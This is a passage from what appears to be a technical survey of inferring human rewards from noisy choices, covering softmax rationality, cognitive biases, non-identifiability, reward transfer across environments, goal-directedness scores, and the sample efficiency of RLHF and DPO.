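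Fitting β also helped when the person had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real users. Fitting β matters even more when the observer combines several kinds of feedback. If people are careful when comparing routes but clumsy when demonstrating them, using the same β for both gives the demonstrations too much weight, and the inferred reward can be wrong in more than its scale. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β.

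### Biases that reveal more

A person with biases can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows what the biases are. Softmax noise already helps because it reveals the size of reward gaps. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that many other departures from rationality help too. It modelled each one as a change to the Bellman equation, the rule that defines long-run value. An optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic person plans only a few steps ahead.

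One study simulated irrational people in 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. It calculated how much probability an observer with the correct model of the person would assign to the true reward. After 30 observed steps, every type of irrationality except a bias in perceiving gains and losses had some setting that made inference better than it was for a rational person. A certain level of optimism was the most informative.

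In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, a driver who planned fewer steps ahead revealed more about their reward. There were four possible rewards, so the observer's log loss (the average of minus the log of the probability assigned to the true reward) was log 4, or 1.386, at first. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so watching them only lowered the log loss to 1.383. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged there, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they swerved off the road to overtake. Watching this driver roughly halved the log loss, to 0.690.

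But the observer has to know about the myopia. When Chan and colleagues made the observer assume a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, the observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a myopic person may walk to a small reward nearby because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The observer then wrongly concludes that the larger reward isn't worth much more to the person.

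A model of the chooser's bias doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of myopia, was often much better than assuming softmax. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, since a slightly wrong model of myopia approximates a myopic person much better than softmax does. The experiments used only simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inferred one.

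### Similar options and wrong menus

Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between two options the same on every menu, fails when options are near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses people's favourite pet by offering the words "dog" and "cat". Half the people choose each. If the program also offers "feline", softmax with equal rewards predicts that the share choosing "dog" will fall from a half to a third. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would divide between the other two words.

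This can happen even if every individual obeys the axiom. Suppose half the people have a scaled reward of 5 for "dog" and 0 for both other words, and the other half have 0 for "dog" and 5 for both other words. Adding "feline" lowers the overall share of "dog" only from 50% to 49.5%, but the share of "cat" falls to 25%. The odds between "dog" and "cat" almost double. (Xu and colleagues list such mixtures of softmax choosers among the models that satisfy the axiom, but this calculation shows that they generally don't.)

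Xu and colleagues argue that preferences for text violate the axiom because almost every message has near-equivalents. This can reverse an inferred preference. They consider answers to a factual question from GPT-3.5, which tends to be brief, and GPT-4, which tends to give more detail. Suppose 70% of people prefer the detailed style and don't care which detailed answer they get. Pairwise choices give a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of GPT-4. But if the menu has one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, each detailed answer gets only 23% of the choices and the brief one gets 30%. Softmax then implies a gap of 0.25 in favour of the brief answer. Offering three detailed answers instead of one lowers the inferred gap by log 3, or 1.10, so the preference reverses unless more than 75% of people prefer the detailed style. Xu and colleagues report this kind of reversal in a reward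 model trained on such menus.

A remedy is to treat options as bundles of attributes. Under the attribute rule, a person first picks an attribute by a rule like Luce's, then picks among the options that have it. If the attributes are "likes dogs" and "likes cats", adding the option "feline" splits the cat lovers but doesn't change what the dog lovers choose. *LESS is More* (2020) extends this idea to trajectories, such as a robot arm's possible paths around an obstacle. Hardly any two paths are identical, so the model measures how similar they are and gives a path less weight when many others resemble it. The observer has to decide what counts as similar, and can also get that wrong.

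The observer may also be wrong about which options were available. Suppose three dishes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the best one has sold out. At β = 1, the diner picks the second dish 73% of the time and the third 27%. An observer who thinks all three were available concludes that the diner likes the first dish least. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme cases, the observer mistakes the best available choice for the worst and updates towards the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about which options were available do much less harm, so an unsure observer can make assumptions that risk those mistakes instead.

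### Errors that repeat

The softmax rule assumes that mistakes are independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 1, a softmax chooser has a two-in-a-million chance of making ten mistakes in a row. An observer who assumes softmax and sees ten in a row will conclude that the person prefers the worse action, even if the person is just following a habit.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) place a prior over whole policies instead of treating each action separately. The observer first expects a reasonably good policy, without knowing which one, and updates on each action the person takes. Once the person has repeated an error a few times, the observer expects them to keep making it. Laidlaw and Dragan report that the method predicted human behaviour as well as models trained to imitate people, with far less data. It also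 matched those models when an AI system had to work with a person.

Predicting behaviour for a given reward is easier than inferring the reward from behaviour. If the observer allows for consistent errors, ten identical choices may reflect either a preference or a habit, so they are weaker evidence about the reward than they would be under softmax.

### Separating reward from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't learn the person's biases and reward together by looking for the simplest combination that explains the behaviour. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into a policy. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy.

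For example, a softmax chooser with reward r and β = 1 has the same policy as one with reward −r and β = −1, who tends to choose what they like least. The observer could also suppose that the person values everything equally and chooses purely from habit, which means setting r to zero and π₀ to the observed policy in the reference-policy formula. These three accounts differ on what the person wants but predict the same choices on that menu, so no amount of data from it can distinguish them.

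We can't use simplicity to choose between the pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Turning a maximiser of r into a minimiser of −r takes only a couple of minus signs. They prove that the complexity of degenerate pairs like these is within a fixed constant of that of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The true pair may well be more complicated, because it has to describe the person's actual biases. An observer who prefers simple explanations therefore can't expect to find the right pair, and must assume something about how the person's behaviour relates to what they value.

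An observer can measure the planner separately, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they gave people known rewards to estimate β. Someone told to reach a goal who generally does so has a positive β on that task. The observer still has to assume that the person adopted the assigned goal and chooses the same way when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this calibration for simplicity rather than practicality.

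Another response is to learn the biases from behaviour on many related tasks. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and others tried this in 2019 and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues note that the method improved very little on assuming softmax, a result Shah's group attributed to the neural network they used for planning. Chan and colleagues also found that assuming roughly the right type of bias is often enough, which suggests that the assumptions could come from psychology and need not be exact. But psychologists also have to assume something about what a person wanted before they can call a choice biased.

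## When does an error in the inferred reward matter?

An error in the inferred reward matters when somebody uses the reward in a situation that depends on the badly estimated part more than the observed choices did. The error makes little difference when predicting the same chooser on the same menu, because a part of the reward that behaviour barely reveals also barely affects that behaviour. It can matter when the menu or environment changes, when an agent acts with a higher β than the person it learned from, or when an agent simply maximises the inferred reward.

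### Predicting the same chooser

If choices come from π and a forecaster predicts them with π′, the forecaster's average log loss is KL(π‖π′) higher than it would be with π. Evidence against π′ builds up at the same rate, so an error too small to detect in n choices adds only a few nats to the total log loss over the next n predictions.

In a large sample, an action's rarity doesn't change the extra loss from errors in the inferred reward, because it doesn't change the curvature-weighted squared error. With three actions and n observed choices, the extra loss is about 1/n nats per prediction, whether the rarest action has a probability of 0.1 or 0.0001.

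The objection also holds for sequential choices in an unchanged environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a link between maximum likelihood and the min-max method, which means a reward that predicts the person well also makes their behaviour look nearly optimal.

Acting on the fitted policy is a little riskier than predicting with it. An agent that follows π′ falls short of the best total by (1/β) KL(π′‖π), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the prediction loss. This shortfall can be large if a rare action is disastrous. When all 100 observed choices were the same action, one of the earlier priors gave an estimated gap of 4.6 at β = 1. If the true gap is 100, predictions based on that estimate lose only 0.01 nats per choice. But an agent that samples from the fitted policy takes the disastrous action about 1% of the time, so it loses about one unit of reward per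 choice on average.

### When the favourite runs out

A diner with β = 1 and rewards of 0 for the curry, −8 for the fish and −9 for the stew orders the fish about once in 3,000 lunches and the stew once in 8,100. After 1,000 lunches, there is a 63% chance that an observer has seen neither ordered, and an 8% chance that they have seen the stew ordered more often than the fish, which would suggest the wrong ranking.

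Now suppose the observer swaps the two rewards, inferring −9 for the fish and −8 for the stew. This error hardly matters while the curry is available. Predictions get worse by 0.0002 nats per lunch, and an agent that orders for the diner by softmax loses 0.0002 units of reward. An agent that always orders the dish with the highest inferred reward loses nothing, because that dish is still the curry.

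When the curry runs out, the second agent orders the stew instead of the fish and loses one unit of reward each time. The diner clearly prefers the fish, and at β = 1 would choose it over the stew 73% of the time.

The KL divergence splits into two parts, which explains the jump. One part concerns whether the diner orders the curry. The other is the divergence for the choice between the remaining dishes, multiplied by the probability of not ordering the curry:

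KL(all dishes) = KL(curry or not) + (1 − π(curry)) × KL(the rest).

Here 1 − π(curry) is 0.00046. Removing the curry removes that factor, so the divergence for the remaining dishes can be up to 2,180 times the divergence for the full menu. The swap reaches this limit because it leaves the curry's probability unchanged and affects only the other two dishes. The swap's divergence rises from 0.0002 to 0.46 nats.

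The same factor makes the error easy to correct once the menu has changed. To gather 3 nats of evidence about which dish the diner prefers, the observer needs about 14,000 lunches when curry is on the menu, but only seven when it isn't. The error is therefore most serious when the agent must act before seeing the diner choose from the new menu, or when one wrong choice does lasting damage.

### A higher β and outright maximisation

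Raising β makes an agent follow the inferred reward more closely, including any errors in it. The table shows how much true reward the agent loses per lunch, on average, by using the swapped rewards instead of the correct ones.

| Menu | How the agent chooses | Loss per lunch |
|---|---|---|
| All three dishes | Softmax, β = 1 | 0.0002 |
| All three dishes | Always the highest inferred reward | 0 |
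| Fish and stew | Softmax, β = 1 | 0.46 |
| Fish and stew | Softmax, β = 5 | 0.99 |
| Fish and stew | Always the highest inferred reward | 1 |

A higher β is harmless on the full menu because the curry's lead is too large for any plausible error to reverse. It is riskier for options that the observed person chose almost equally often. Multiplying β by k raises the odds between any two actions to the kth power, so inferred odds that are 10% too high become 2.6 times the correct odds when β is ten times larger.

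Noisy choices can hide a large reward gap. Someone with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 picks the better of two options only 52.5% of the time, so in 100 choices there is about a 27% chance that they pick the worse option more often. An agent that gets the ranking backwards loses 0.05 units of reward per choice if it is as noisy as the person, but 0.99 units at β = 5, even though the menu is the same. The error does little harm at β = 0.1 only because choices that noisy barely depend on the reward gap.

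Maximising the estimated reward outright creates a further problem when there are many poorly known options, because the observer has probably overestimated the reward of the option with the highest estimate. Suppose one of 100 dishes is worth −8 and the rest −9, and the observer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The dish with the highest estimate is the best one only 8% of the time, and its estimate is about 2.5 too high on average.

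In sequential problems, a maximising agent should also not just copy the person's most frequent action. Suppose one door leads to a room with ten options worth 0 each, and another to a room with a single option worth 1. Without discounting, a softmax chooser at β = 1 values the first room at log 10, or 2.30, because of the entropy bonus. They take the first door 79% of the time, although a maximiser should take the second.

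The log-policy reward gives the right answer if the agent sums it over both steps. The total is log 0.786 + log 0.1 = −2.54 through the first door and log 0.214 + log 1 = −1.54 through the second, a difference of exactly 1, which is the true gap. So with unlimited data, maximising an inferred reward is safe as long as the environment stays the same. Probabilities estimated from limited data contain errors that don't cancel in this way.

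### Carrying a reward to a new environment

A new environment changes where actions lead, so shaping terms that used to cancel may no longer cancel. The earlier results on identifying rewards from two environments assumed the observer knew both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

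In one example, two environments are enough to infer the reward in theory but not in practice. The expert gets a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second. The expert therefore chooses almost at random in both, and this behaviour is almost equally consistent with the true reward and its opposite. An observer who knew the policies exactly could use the tiny effect to tell the two rewards apart. But if an observer with imperfect knowledge infers the opposite reward, an agent that uses it in a third environment, where actions have a large effect in one of the two states, falls 4.81 short of the best discounted total of reward and entropy.

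Whether an error in the inferred reward matters depends on how different the two environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of reward changes that have no effect on behaviour there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angles between the two subspaces. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant shifts. If the second angle, θ₂, is also close to zero, some reward change other than a constant shift has no effect on behaviour in one environment and almost none in the other.

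They assume that both experts are exactly optimal for the same reward plus an entropy bonus, and that every state gets some minimum share of visits. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the agent's shortfall in any new environment with the same states and actions is at most

constant × ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2).

Halving a small angle thus roughly quadruples the bound. The bound's constant can be very large. For Shannon entropy, it contains the factor exp(2βR/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. With β = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. It comes from the flattest part of the softmax curve that the allowed rewards can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case, which later work may improve.

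A reward inferred from a single expert transfers to environments whose shaping subspace is nearly the same as the original one, because errors that the expert's choices could not reveal still have little effect on the policy there. This reverses the requirement for learning from several experts, whose environments should differ from each other.

The experiments fit the theory. Two simulated experts crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better in a south wind and in a grid where the actions' effects were swapped.

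In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which environment to watch the expert in. For each candidate environment, they find the reward change whose curvature in that environment is largest relative to its total curvature in the observations so far. Multiplying this ratio by a bound on the estimation error gives an upper bound on the agent's shortfall in that environment. After n lunches with the full menu, the ratio for the diner is 1/n if the curry is still available and 2,180/n if it has run out. After an initial round of all the environments, the observer chooses the one with the highest ratio. If a reward change doesn't affect the expert's choices in any available environment but matters in a new one, the bound for the new environment includes an extra term that more observations can't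 reduce.

In a test with 100 random mazes, an observer that skipped the initial round and chose its own mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The first observer often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward. In another test, the observer learned from ten varied environments, and the researchers then tried what it had learned in 1,000 new ones. The worst shortfall was 0.126 when the observer chose the environments and 0.196 when it took them in turn. A reward learned in one environment did worse (0.244) than copying the expert's policy without inferring a reward (0.200). These were small problems with a known β, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

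Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors carry over from one environment to another. They assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman equations in the source environment and that the same reward applies in the target, where the observer has a record of transitions but not of rewards. They fix a normalisation in advance, such as a reward of zero for one action in each state. The choice of normalisation can matter more than any sampling error. In the beach example, one normalisation gave the trip reward. When the discount factor falls to 0.5, the policy for that reward leads to the beach 98.9% of the time instead of the correct 62%.

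Given the normalisation, the obvious method is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it. If the fitted values don't quite satisfy the source environment's equations, the remaining error carries over into the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. This in effect adds a correction to the target equation that cancels the remaining error to first order, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities still affect the result.

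One experiment compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatments, using 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 target episodes. With a temperature (1/β) of 0.05 in the target, the joint method cut the squared error in the value of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had more than three times the squared reward error of the two-step method (18.6 against 5.6), yet its policy was slightly better. The variant estimated the no-treatment baseline poorly, and that error affected all the other rewards. So the objection that reward errors are harmless has some merit even after a change of environment. A large error in the reward may hardly affect the policy, although it can still badly mislead someone who wants to know how well patients will do.

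### Averaging over compatible rewards

Often there is no second environment to learn from. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who must plan for a new environment, possibly with a limit on costs, using only one expert's demonstrations. The observer could pick any reward compatible with the demonstrations, but it may be the wrong one. Another option is to minimise the worst possible shortfall over all compatible rewards within some range, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average shortfall.

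The shortfall is the best achievable value minus the value of the agent's policy. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the best policy for a single reward, the average or centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid under three models of the expert, including the soft Bellman equations, and give an efficient way to estimate it from demonstrations.

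The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally is common, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before the observer has seen anything. In the two-door example, if every door and every option gets an independent reward from this range, the first door is the better choice 78% of the time, because the best of ten options tends to beat a single one. They instead choose weights that make the policies the expert might demonstrate equally likely in advance. This removes the bias, though someone with knowledge of what people value would have reason to use different weights.

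Averaging can't supply the missing information. In the beach example, the observer is missing one number for each state. If the weights make these numbers average to zero, the averaged reward is the log-policy reward. When the discount factor falls to 0.5, an agent with this reward still goes to the beach 71% of the time. This is much closer to the correct 62% than the result from the trip reward, but the agent has only repeated the old behaviour. Similarly, if the diner's observer has seen neither fish nor stew and treats them symmetrically, the averaged reward ranks them equally, and the agent is right half the time.

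### Attributing goals to an agent

A claim that an agent pursues some goal is also a claim about its reward. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score for such claims in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), partly because many concerns about AI involve systems that pursue goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

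The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To compute it for a given utility function (their term for the reward), one takes the softmax policies for that function at every β, including negative ones, and finds the policy that best predicts the agent. The score is how much better its average log probability is than that of a uniformly random policy. For a single choice among n actions, this equals

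KL(π‖uniform) − min over β of KL(π‖π_β),

where π is the agent's real policy and π_β is the softmax policy for the proposed utility function. If a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, its score for wanting cheese is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two actions. For sequences, one uses the soft Bellman equations and adds up the scores of all the decisions.

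Because β is fitted, doubling the utilities or reversing their sign leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore measures how well a goal explains the behaviour, not how much the agent cares about it. It can also be almost the same for goals that differ in important ways. For the diner with all three dishes available, the true rewards score 1.0944, a utility function that treats fish and stew as equally bad scores 1.0943, and one that swaps them scores 1.0941. The true and swapped versions differ by the same 0.0002 nats as before, so telling them apart would again take about 14,000 lunches. But when the curry runs out, they favour serving different dishes.

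The highest-scoring goal may not be the real one either. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region in a small grid and enlarged the region in steps. This made the task easier, so doing well was less of an achievement and the score for the true reward fell. But the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true one. An observer who trusted the score would have concluded that the agents didn't care about the other goal squares. Blocking the nearest squares would be a good test, because the two utility functions predict different behavior in that case.

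Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask how one could distinguish a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or that just wants to stop being hungry. In their view, the score measures how well a formal model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. This is a fair description, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. But two goals are easier to tell apart in some situations than in others. A mouse that wants one particular piece of cheese and a mouse that wants any cheese behave alike when that piece is the only one in the maze, and differently once somebody replaces it with another. Some finer distinctions will always be beyond any available test, but these matter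 only if the agent later faces a situation in which they lead to different choices. As related future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest intervening on a system's surroundings to see which of the proposed goals still predicts what it does.

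## How does the distortion affect language models trained from human preferences?

Training a language model on human preferences usually involves two softmaxes, and both contribute to the distortion. The first describes how annotators choose between two answers to a prompt, and it limits how accurately developers can learn the reward. The second describes the trained model, because a penalty for departing from a reference model makes the best policy a softmax policy. It determines how much the remaining errors in the learned reward change the model's behaviour.

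### From annotators to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry rule,

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))),

with rewards measured on a scale that makes the annotators' β equal to 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model π to maximise

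average reward − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model and τ is the penalty weight. The optimum is the softmax with a reference policy derived earlier, with τ in the place of 1/β:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Kim and colleagues note that τ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the optimal model responds to differences in reward 10 to 100 times as strongly as the annotators do. The table is for a reference model that is equally likely to write either answer.

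| Reward gap | Share of annotators' choices for the better answer | Optimal model's odds for the better answer, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 148 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 22,026 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |

Small errors in the fitted reward can therefore change the policy a lot. If two answers are equally good, the reward gap estimated from 400 comparisons has a standard error of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, an error of that size changes the model's odds of choosing one answer over the other by a factor of 2.7.

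### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, set out the derivation. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

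r(x,y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap:

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − τ log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)).

The quantity τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is the model's implicit reward for answer y to prompt x. DPO puts the difference between two answers' implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry rule and adjusts π to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. Because Z(x) depends on the prompt, implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

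Suppose training doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′. At τ = 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, which predicts that annotators pick y 53.5% of the time. If they pick it 90% of the time, the gap has to be 2.20, which requires the odds of y against y′ to rise by a factor of 3.5 billion.

When each pair has only one label, a model that could set every answer's probability separately would fit the labels best with an infinite gap, as happens with an action that nobody chooses. A real model's gaps stay finite because it shares parameters across answers and is trained for a limited number of steps. The size of the gaps may therefore reflect the training procedure as well as the strength of the annotators' preferences.

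### Lopsided comparisons and the exponential factor

When annotators nearly always prefer the same answer, their choices provide little information about how much better it is. Estimating a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons, compared with 400 for a gap of zero. Errors in the gap matter if the reference model rarely writes the better answer. Suppose the reference odds against that answer are e⁵⁰ to 1 and τ = 0.1. A gap of 5 then makes the odds even, while overestimating the gap by 0.1 makes them 2.7 to 1 in favor of the better answer. Reference odds can be this extreme because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

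Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain how the same flatness gets into bounds on the number of comparisons. The proofs first bound the error in predicted preference probabilities, then convert it into an error in the reward:

error in reward gap ≈ error in probability / (p(1 − p)).

An error of 0.001 in the preference probability p becomes an error of about 0.005 in the inferred reward gap when the gap is 1, and about 0.15 when the gap is 5. If gaps can be as large as R_max, the divisor p(1 − p) can be as small as about exp(−R_max), so the bound contains a factor of order exp(R_max). Logistic bandits have a similar constant.

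Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of existing algorithms, which often compare an answer from the current model with one from a weaker model. Suppose the weak answer has a reward of 0 and two good answers have rewards of 6 and 8. The good answers beat the weak one 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. Estimating the gap between the good answers with a standard error of 1 takes about 6,800 comparisons with the weak answer, but only about ten if the good answers are compared directly.

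Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves the opponent in stages. Within each stage, it compares the current model's answers with those from a fixed sampler. It also adds a bonus for policies that it predicts will often beat the sampler, which encourages the model to try answers whose quality is uncertain. The policy trained in one stage becomes the sampler for the next.

The proof relies on an inequality for an answer y whose reward exceeds that of the sampler's answer y′ by at most 1. If y\* is the best answer, then

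r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

With a good enough sampler, small errors in win rates therefore imply small errors in reward. A poor sampler is still useful, because if the best answer nearly always beats the sampler's answers, a policy with almost the same win rate must also be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. Repeating this for about R_max stages is enough to reach a good sampler.

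To get within ε of the best expected reward, SE-POPO needs on the order of d R_max⁷/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the preference model. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million while exp(R_max) is only 22,000, and R_max⁷ stays larger until R_max passes about 21. The bound is therefore an improvement over exponential growth in R_max mainly for very large reward ranges.

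The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly and that the set of candidate rewards includes the true one. It requires preference probabilities to be linear in known features of the prompt and the two answers, though an appendix relaxes this. The best policy must also not be too far from the reference model in KL divergence, and τ must shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

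Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model in place of the annotators. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, against 72.4% for DPO with fresh samples in each round and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rates were 40.1% for SE-POPO, 36.1% for DPO and 38.2% for XPO. These results suggest a modest benefit from exploration, but they don't test the change from exponential to polynomial growth, which would require varying the reward range.

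### Sampling from the improving model

Kim and colleagues show that ordinary DPO also benefits from fresh comparisons, without an exploration bonus. In each round, their on-policy version samples pairs of answers from the current model, gets them labelled, and trains a new model on that batch. The penalty is always relative to the original reference model.

The analysis uses the factor C introduced earlier, which compares the variance of a reward change under two policies. A large C means answers sampled from one policy give little information about the rewards that matter for the other. As the current model approaches the target policy, C falls, so the next batch gives more information and brings the model closer still.

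Kim and colleagues first prove a limit for any method that collects labels only for answers sampled from the original model. In their worst case, the target policy makes all answers about equally likely, while the original model almost always produces the same one. The squared error of any such method then shrinks no faster than C/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

For a softmax model with known features, on-policy DPO does better. If each batch is large enough, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Let R be the largest distance of the model's parameters from those of the reference model. To reach an error of ε, the two methods need roughly

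- C/ε² comparisons, using only the original model's answers,
- the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) comparisons, using fresh answers.

With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 1,000,000 and 46,000, ignoring constants and other logarithms. On-policy sampling needs a first batch of about C comparisons, so it still depends on the original model.

Each softmax contributes an exponential factor to these bounds. The model's softmax contributes C, which can be as large as exp(2R) in general. The annotators' softmax contributes the square of exp(2τR), where τR is the largest possible size of a reward. If τ = 0.1 and rewards have size at most 1, then R is 10. The general limit on C is then 485 million, whereas the annotators' factor is only 55 after squaring. Kim and colleagues treat the annotators' factor as a constant by assuming that τ is about 1/R.

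Their second algorithm removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current model, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution over prompts and answers, chosen in advance to keep the uncertainty about every answer's reward low. It needs about dR²/ε² comparisons per round for d features, but the designer must solve an optimisation problem for every prompt.

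In a test on general chat, Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already tuned to follow instructions, again using a reward model as the annotator. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over the original model's answers | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
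| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

In a second test, on summarisation, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first batch stopped improving after one pass. Part of on-policy training's advantage in these comparisons comes from the new labels it receives in every round. The comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from having more labels and how much from better-chosen answers.

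### Choosing pairs with the Fisher matrix

Generating answers costs much less than paying people to compare them, so Han and colleagues generate many answers first and then choose which pairs to label. They assume all the labels come back in one batch, so the choice of pairs can't depend on earlier labels.

Their criterion combines two matrices. The first, I, is the Fisher matrix of the policy, which measures how much each error in the model's parameters would change its behaviour. The second, Σ_D, measures how well a design D, a distribution over pairs, covers each direction of error. Han and colleagues minimise

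tr(I Σ_D†),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † denotes the inverse, ignoring directions that no comparison can reveal. Errors in the reward therefore count only as far as they affect the policy.

If the model has a separate score for every answer to one prompt, I is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Σ_D is τ² times the Laplacian from the earlier discussion of comparison designs. By the pairwise formula for variance, the criterion is then proportional to

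Σ π(y) π(y′) v(y,y′), with each pair counted once,

where v(y,y′) is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap between y and y′ when all the answers are equally good. A gap matters most if the model often writes both answers.

For example, three answers might have the same probabilities as before: 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The number of comparisons needed for a given loss is proportional to the value in the last column.

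| Design | Share of A–B pairs | Share of A–C pairs | Share of B–C pairs | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.399 |
| Answers drawn from the model, without repeats | 98.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.446 |
| Best design | 84% | 8% | 8% | 0.253 |

Comparing mainly the common answers is worse than comparing all pairs equally, because it leaves C's reward so uncertain that the uncertainty matters despite C's small weight. The best design still allocates most labels to A and B.

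Han and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, DPO's shortfall from the best total of reward and KL penalty is at most a constant times tr(I Σ_D†)/n. They also prove a lower bound of the same form on any estimator's shortfall, averaged over a prior. The shortfall is proportional to a KL divergence, so the matrix I determines how much each parameter error adds to the shortfall, and Σ_D determines how large the errors are.

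The ideal design depends on the trained model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues calculate both matrices from the reference model. They prove in a second theorem that the resulting criterion is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the factor depends on how far the trained model is from the reference model.

Σ_D gives close calls and lopsided pairs equal weight. A more exact measure would multiply each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), as Bong and Rinaldo did for rankings. The constants in the theorems account for this factor instead, and they can become very large when the reward range is wide. The designer cannot know which pairs are lopsided before collecting labels, but could estimate this from a first batch.

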